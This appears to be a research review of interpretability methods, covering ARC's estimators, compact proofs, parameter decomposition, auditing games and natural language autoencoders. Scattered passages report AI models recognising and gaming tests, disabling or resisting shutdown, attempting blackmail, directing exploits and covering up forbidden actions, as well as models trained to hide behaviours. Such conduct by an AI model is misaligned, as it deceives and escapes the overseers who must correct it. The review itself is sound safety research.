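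ARC then spent about six months on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC measured performance by cumulative squared error, the sum of squared errors as the computing budget grows. After m samples, a sampler's expected squared error is proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This sum grows slowly, reaching about 14 after a million terms, so a speedup slightly better than logarithmic is enough to make the total finite.

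*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports estimators with finite cumulative squared error for three problems: random logical formulas, contractions of random tensors (sums of products of entries from several tables of random numbers), and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators. The covariance result holds even in the worst case.

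During a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an estimator looks up. Extending the refutation to running time may require an assumption about which problems are hard to compute, so ARC describes its main conjecture only as very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

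ARC had hoped to use the conjecture to avoid defining "mechanistic". People or AI systems could instead have searched for any estimator with a finite total, which is a purely formal property. Even without the counterexample, this property would have been an imperfect substitute for a definition, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has the same advantage over sampling and is not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues call spending about a person-year on this work a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them.

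### Trained networks

Random networks are the easy case because wide random weights keep the activations close to normally distributed. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. Hilton compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. For the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder, ARC would need an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step to record which cumulants now matter.

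In late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer is trained. But Michael Winer, who also worked on the MLP paper, writes in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the center does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He says good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

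ARC plans to watch training because a finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code, in any reasonable time, than from running it. If an algorithm could be hidden this way in a network's weights, an estimator given only the weights would fail. ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as it appears during training.

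### Inputs without a formula

Wu and colleagues draw their inputs from a normal distribution, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a chatbot. This matters especially for rare events. If the three conditions in ARC's catastrophe example tend to occur together in real messages, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate that is far too low, and studying the network alone may not reveal the correlation.

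Winer replies that sampling is a safe way to learn about the inputs if the analysis of the network is mechanistic. Training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. He also argues that knowing something about the inputs can reduce the number of samples needed.

For example, suppose the ReLU neuron's inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. A researcher who averages the neuron's outputs over T inputs gets an expected squared error of about 0.34/T. If she instead estimates the mean of the inputs and calculates the average output from a formula, the error is about 0.25/T, so she needs 27 per cent fewer inputs for the same accuracy. But she has to know that the inputs are normal, and real messages don't follow such a simple family of distributions. Winer admits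 that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, thought this was where the programme was most likely to fail. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, which no analysis of the network can explain further. An explanation therefore has to assume some regularities in the data. But if it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would not help detect deception. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which assumptions to allow.

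He raised two related problems. The first is how to divide a limited budget for explanation. A model may represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity causes both. A search that gets credit for connecting these facts could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model relevant to deception. The second problem arises when we explain behavior by goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent staff want it there. But if an AI guards a diamond, the explanation "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both an honest guard and one that has tampered with the cameras.

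In a 2026 comment on the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave bolder answers than ARC had in 2025. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to calculate how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would take only facts about outside data as given, and it prefers simpler facts. One very simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a reasonable learning method would not treat it as a basic fact about the data.

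This plan also changes the budget problem. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, would describe the structure that training created, and the estimator would use extra compute to work out unimportant details when they come up. On goals, the researcher agrees with Matolcsi that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the new one is safe.

These answers make the programme easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on chess by attributing it to an unexplainable regularity. The researcher acknowledges that they also make the programme more ambitious, and ARC has not yet demonstrated them on a trained network. Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower.

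### An explanation that nobody can read

ARC expects that its explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It accepts this because only the estimator has to use them. This is reasonable for common events, since anyone can check the estimate against a large sample without reading the explanation.

The rarest events can't be checked this way. Even the 17 billion samples that Wu and colleagues used as ground truth could not confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Developers would have to rely on a proof, or on the method's track record on more common events. They would also learn that a catastrophe was possible without necessarily learning what it would be or what would cause it.

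Some triggers might be too rare even for a good estimator. ARC considers a model that becomes dangerous only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factorised. Nobody can write down this input, so any distribution that developers can sample from would give it a negligible probability. ARC says its methods will need to handle distributions that are impractical to sample from. Replying to Matolcsi, Hilton said one of the objections that worried him most was that such tiny estimates could get "lost in the noise".

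The estimate also depends on the catastrophe detector. If the model is more capable than the detector, it may find harmful actions that the detector classifies as safe. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would miss these actions. ARC hopes to catch them by checking whether an output looks safe for the usual reasons, an idea it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. According to Winer, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

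## What would count as fully understanding a small network?

Anyone can run a tiny network on as many inputs as they like and record every step, but the result is a lookup table, which contains no mechanism. A definition of full understanding therefore needs a reason to reject the table or a rule for when to accept it. Researchers have tried requiring a short proof, counting unexplained coincidences, and dividing the weights into parts that can be switched off separately. The definitions are now fairly precise, but the largest trained network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

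### Short proofs of accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) judges an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network is accurate. In each proof, a program computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A good explanation should give a number close to the true accuracy (a tight bound) from a program that needs little computation (a short proof).

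"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

The brute-force proof ignores this mechanism and runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof uses the structure of the head to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and assume the worst case for everything else.

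| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Free parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The averaging trick in the last row reduces a common source of looseness in the bound. When two terms depend on the same number, a proof that uses little compute takes the worst case of each term separately, as if the number could have two values at once. Moving the average of one term into the other before taking the worst cases doubles the bound with about the same compute.

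The bounds fall mainly because a proof has to allow for every way that small errors could combine. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1, so the network is almost always right. But a proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the network is right. The alternative is to calculate the total for every input, which makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices separately. The worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the bound became trivial.

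Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. This supports using bounds to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations produced by any method. But a bound may be poor either because the explanation is wrong or because it is right about everything except noise that has no short description. Gross and colleagues suspect that such noise is common. They also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

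### Counting coincidences

ARC funded that project but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long term. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that treat parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In the example above, such an explanation would estimate the total error at about 1, and would have to change if the signs turned out to match. On the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

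To grade these explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that just happened to be true. The second measures how unlikely the result still is once we know the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits and outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. Its upper and lower halves each read all eight bits, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

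| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 × log₂(2) = 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 | 107 bits |
| The lower half is the exact negation of the upper half | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output had a one in two chance of being TRUE. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit and saves about 149. The last explanation takes 1 bit for the OR gate, 15 for the matching pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the matching pairs of AND and OR gates. It makes every output certain, because "something or its negation" is always true.

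This method doesn't always reject a lookup table. In a version of the circuit with only two inputs, the same full explanation would take 5 bits, while listing the four outputs would take 4. ARC says that a table is good enough if no other explanation takes fewer bits in total.

ARC's *AlgZoo* defines full understanding as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. For example, picking the best of about 1,000 random networks applies about 10 bits of optimisation. ARC uses this criterion to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation.

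Both sides of this comparison are hard to determine. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that the gate could only have been AND or OR. If it could have been any of the 16 functions of two bits, identifying it would take 4 bits. ARC acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For a trained network, nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation training applied, although the number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit.

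### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition requires an explanation to account for the weights themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for parts that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few parts as possible on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions has a natural decomposition. Its weight matrix is

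| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Each of the three parts keeps one column of the matrix and has zeros elsewhere, so the parts sum to the matrix. If only the first feature is present, the network multiplies the other two columns by zero, so ablating them doesn't change the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would give at most two parts here because the matrix has only two rows.

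Braun and colleagues' method, APD, recovered the directions almost perfectly in a network with five features in two dimensions, but the parts were about 11 per cent too short. The method was also expensive, since every part was as large as the whole network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by building each weight matrix W from rank-one matrices, which read one direction and write to another:

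W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

For each input, small auxiliary networks predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part. The method, SPD, then multiplies each part by a random number between its g and 1, and checks whether the network's output stays the same. A part with g = 1 remains intact, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount. Apart from an extra term that repeats the output check one layer at a time, the training objective is

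loss = error in the weights + β₁ × error in the output + β₂ × sum of gᵖ

where β₁, β₂ and p are positive constants. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so a part should keep a high g only if the output depends on it.

The random scaling prevents cheating with a lookup table built from weights, in which each training input has its own part that produces the right output when all the other parts are off. The scaling leaves many of those other parts partly on, which ruins the output.

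SPD got both the directions and the lengths almost exactly right on the five-feature network. Another toy network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. For the weights coming out, APD also found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that always acted together as a single mechanism. The SPD paper concludes that the APD result was wrong, partly because SPD reproduced the original computation more cleanly. This is plausible, but the researchers say they were originally unsure of the right answer for the output weights, so they settled on it partly by using the method they were testing.

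The latest version, VPD, has been tried on a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added two terms to the objective. One searches for the way of scaling unimportant parts that does the most damage, and the other penalizes parts that are important too often. They found 9,972 parts in use, with an average of 205 mattering at each position in the text.

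| Parts switched on | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts scaled randomly | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition has some promising properties. When the researchers allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoder dictionaries kept growing. One pair of parts also accounted for attention to recent words across several attention heads. Analyzing each head separately would have split up this behavior.

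However, 205 parts reproduce the model only about as well as an eighth of its training would. The supposedly unimportant parts also matter in some combinations. When a search looked for the most damaging way to scale them, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but don't think it should be total, because an extensive search can add up random noise from parts that are barely involved. Compact proofs have the same difficulty with worst cases. Nobody yet knows how much robustness to require.

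Even a perfectly robust decomposition would leave the explanation incomplete. The researchers can trace which parts influence which others, but their diagrams cannot compute an output without the original model. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is.

### The second-largest number

The networks in AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads n numbers one at a time and keeps d hidden values, h, which start at zero. For each new number x, it computes

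new h = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

and after the last number it multiplies h by W_oh to give a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the answer. W_hi has d entries, W_hh has d² and W_oh has nd, so the network has d + d² + nd parameters in all. With d = 16 and n = 10, this is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes takes a list of two numbers and has two hidden values and 10 parameters. ARC used its analysis to build a version by hand that is always right. Its final hidden values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. For the list 3, 5 they are 2 and 0. The score for the first position is the first hidden value minus the second, which is 2, and the score for the second position is −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

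The trained version is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so ARC could divide the possible inputs into regions and check the formula in each. In two regions, the network is accurate only because two coefficients agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, and the remaining mismatch accounts for the errors. ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the other regions and 22 for the two near-matches. Training plausibly had to supply this total of 40 bits, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

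The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden values and reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking similar regions separately. The network is 98.5 per cent accurate, and estimating its accuracy this way was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

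### Where the 432-parameter analysis stopped

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3 per cent of the time. For this network, ARC analysed individual neurons instead of regions, and found two that work almost independently of the rest. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, neuron 2 is about 3 and neuron 4 is about 2.

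Neurons 1 and 6 each take a similar maximum, leaving out other recent numbers, and subtract the latest number. These maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99 per cent accurate.

But ARC's account covers only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons (the fifth, neuron 7, holds the overall maximum minus the latest number). Most of the other 11 have many strong connections. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore could not use its account to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

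ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same compute. Because one estimate could be right by luck, entrants should average their errors over versions of the network with noise added to the weights. Sampling is hard to match because running the network on one list takes only about 2,900 multiplications. About 2.9 million multiplications are enough to run 1,000 random lists and measure the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

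Readers of the post have made some progress. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Keane found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero. Its hidden values then follow a spiral over time, and the angle indicates the position. If the active neurons at each step are already known, the whole computation reduces to linear maps.

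An explanation of how the network handles two numbers predicts 100 per cent accuracy, so the errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. A full explanation has to predict from the weights how often that interference changes the answer. Keane's published code takes the pattern of active neurons as given and does not estimate the accuracy.

No person or AI system appears to have published a solution by early December 2026. At least one entrant in ARC's separate contest on random networks left almost all of the research to language models, but random networks have no trained structure to explain.

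### Do tiny networks matter?

These failures may be weak evidence about large models. Small networks may be unusually hard to understand because they have to use the same few neurons for everything. ARC's handmade network is easier to explain and more accurate than the trained one, partly because it has six more hidden neurons. APD likewise worked better with 40 features in 10 dimensions than with five in two, where the features interfered more. ARC's estimates for random networks also improve with width.

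ARC argues that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a full explanation of a language model would have to include how it does them. This doesn't quite answer the objection, since a language model could find the second-largest number by a less compact and more readable method, like the handmade network's.

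The reply is stronger as an argument about the standard of explanation. Five readable neurons would look like good progress in a large model, where nobody could say how much of the behaviour they left unexplained. In the 432-parameter network, the shortfall is obvious because the explanation has to account for the figure of 95.3 per cent. A method that works only on large models might still exist, but its inventors would need an equally strict way to show that it left out nothing important.

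## Does an interpretability tool help with a practical task?

A tool can be useful without explaining everything a network does. Many researchers therefore now ask whether a person or an AI agent does a job better with the tool than without it, instead of whether an explanation is complete. In tests from 2026, tools that read a model's activations sometimes helped, but well-designed prompting usually helped more. Three such tools gave no help on behaviour that nobody had planted in the model.

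### Improvement over the best simple method

This version of the problem has all four parts of a well-defined problem. The input is a model and a job to do with it, and the form of the answer depends on the job. The scoring rule must work without the tool, because a tool whose own output decided the score would confirm itself. The baseline is the best simple method. The quantity of interest is the uplift:

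uplift = score with the tool − score without it

Suppose an auditor has to find out what is wrong with each of 100 models. She succeeds with 35 by chatting to them, with 42 if she can also read their activations, and with 55 if she instead has a program that writes more varied questions for her. Reading activations helps, with an uplift of 7 models, but an auditor with time for only one aid would do better with the questions. A paper that reported only the first two numbers would be accurate, but it could mislead readers about which aid to use.

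### DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own, and that most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team's negative results with SAEs also influenced the decision. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the SAEs' reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be, or what a partial improvement would make possible.

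They recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as finding hidden aims in future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers need a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success should indicate progress towards the goal. To check a proposed task, researchers should ask whether success would make them more confident of that progress.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. To weaken the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic's researchers computed a direction in activation space from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers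 had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and SAEs did not give them a better direction.

This result has a possible confound. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but say that researchers need to check for it.

They also recommend trying the easy methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a simple probe. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they never examined its activations.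 Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

A proxy task can still test understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model misbehaves could predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the misbehaviour. But any proxy task can become misleading if people optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, for instance, could get a perfect score on a test made of such admissions. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to replace the task when they do.

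### The case for aiming at full understanding

Four days later Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that knowing the mechanism is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits several hypotheses, as it would if the model were scheming. He also thinks this knowledge is more likely to apply to future models, which may be very different from today's.

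Gao had recently worked on a project at OpenAI that trained small transformers while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero. Each neuron in such a weight-sparse transformer has only a few connections, which makes the circuits for simple tasks small enough to trace by hand. One task was to choose the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program. The size of the circuit needed to do a task well gives ambitious research a number to improve. However, a weight-sparse model needs far more compute than an ordinary model of the same ability, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

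If Goodfire is right that most neurons are readable, the case for ambitious interpretability research grew stronger in 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers can then study the network directly and have AI agents run many experiments to test explanations.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one person objected that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue with it, but they disagree among themselves about how large that part should be.

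They mainly argue that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. By these rough estimates, most of the researchers were still working on the ambitious approach.

The two sides disagree most about how to judge unfinished work. Nanda and colleagues want to evaluate reverse-engineering by its practical results, like any other approach. This is fair if methods that eventually work usually show some benefit early. But ARC's attempt to beat sampling, for instance, has no result yet on a trained network, so it would fail any practical test today, whether or not its theory is right.

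### Anthropic's change of priorities

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

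One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know why. Lindsey also reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, so developers need better ways to predict its effects.

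The concern about written reasoning complicates DeepMind's advice to try easy methods first. The shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini's written reasoning showed the confusion. If future models do more of their thinking internally, reading their written reasoning will reveal less, and a tool that performs worse than this simple baseline today could become the best option without improving.

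According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding research. The Sonnet 4.5 project began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. They noticed that it then attempted blackmail more often in a test scenario. If they had set out to find the direction that produced the most blackmail, they would have learned little about how the model normally behaves.

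### Auditing games

A practical test needs an answer that the experimenters know and the investigators don't. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, and an investigator has to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, with teams of researchers as investigators. Nanda and colleagues consider it a good but imperfect proxy task. The investigators could search a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

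One game also gives little evidence about which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, opposing the regulation of AI and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then had stronger training against admitting the behaviour than the other.

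The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in each experiment it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and another model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

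Some of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. User persona sampling has the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. Text completion removes the chat format. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second model writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results.

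The white-box tools use the model's activations. They include SAEs, steering vectors, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering vectors are directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Games won |
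|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The difference between no tool and the unscaffolded tools is too small to mean anything. The scaffolded tools clearly helped, but part of their lead may come from extra work that wasn't counted in the budget. The 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, so the agent saw many more of the target's responses for the same amount of its own writing.

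Petri did worse than ordinary chat overall, but better for some behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 games, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 games with Petri's summaries and 60 with ordinary chat. An average over 14 behaviours can therefore hide differences in which behaviours each method helps identify.

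Among the white-box tools, activation oracles and one type of steering vector did best. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

### Why the way a behaviour was trained in matters

The models that learned their behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than those trained on conversations. With scaffolded text completion, the agent won 86.6 per cent of games against the document-trained models that were less strongly trained not to confess, and 82.6 per cent against those more strongly trained not to. Its overall win rate was 58.0 per cent and all four groups have 14 models, so it must have averaged about 31 per cent against the models trained on conversations.

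The white-box tools showed a similar pattern. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to an average of 46.9 per cent if the models were document-trained, but made almost no difference if they were conversation-trained. On models with the stronger training, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the agent perform worse.

So a researcher who tested white-box tools only on the easiest group would conclude that they work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple interpretability methods could recover what some document-trained models had been trained on. This kind of training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. If so, a tool could succeed by detecting recent training on a narrow subject, which would not help find a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training.

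The researchers also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Repeating full games for every design choice would have taken too many resources, so they developed the tools on 12 of the models with a less demanding test of whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but gave the agent no advantage. The agent used them too little, could not separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools, so the ranking may not hold for later models.

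### Turning activations into text and back

The output of an SAE is hard to use because someone still has to work out what each latent means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replaces the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study:

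1. The verbaliser receives an activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an activation, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through written words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

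This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that transmits the activation perfectly but means nothing to a person. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable language. Further training raises the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

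The NLA's descriptions can correspond to something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse throughout the description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

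But the descriptions also include made-up details. One description for the same couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Readers can check such a claim against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

### The result on an auditing game

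A high explained variance would not show that NLAs are useful, and DeepMind had made the same complaint about SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested NLAs on the hidden goal from the 2025 game. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It has all these habits because it learned about supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and learned to exploit those biases. To win, the auditor has to find this cause, not just list the habits.

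The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it had an NLA but could not search the target's training data. Without the NLA, it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, though the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

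Access to the training data changed the result. When the auditor could search all the data, NLAs still raised the success rate, but SAEs did not. When it could search only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did better with this smaller collection because, when they had all the data, they tended to assume the problem came from a later stage of training and spent most of their time searching the wrong part.

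The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that contained none of the planted documents, so neither could simply retrieve them. However, they chose a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not their common cause, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also tested only one target model, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

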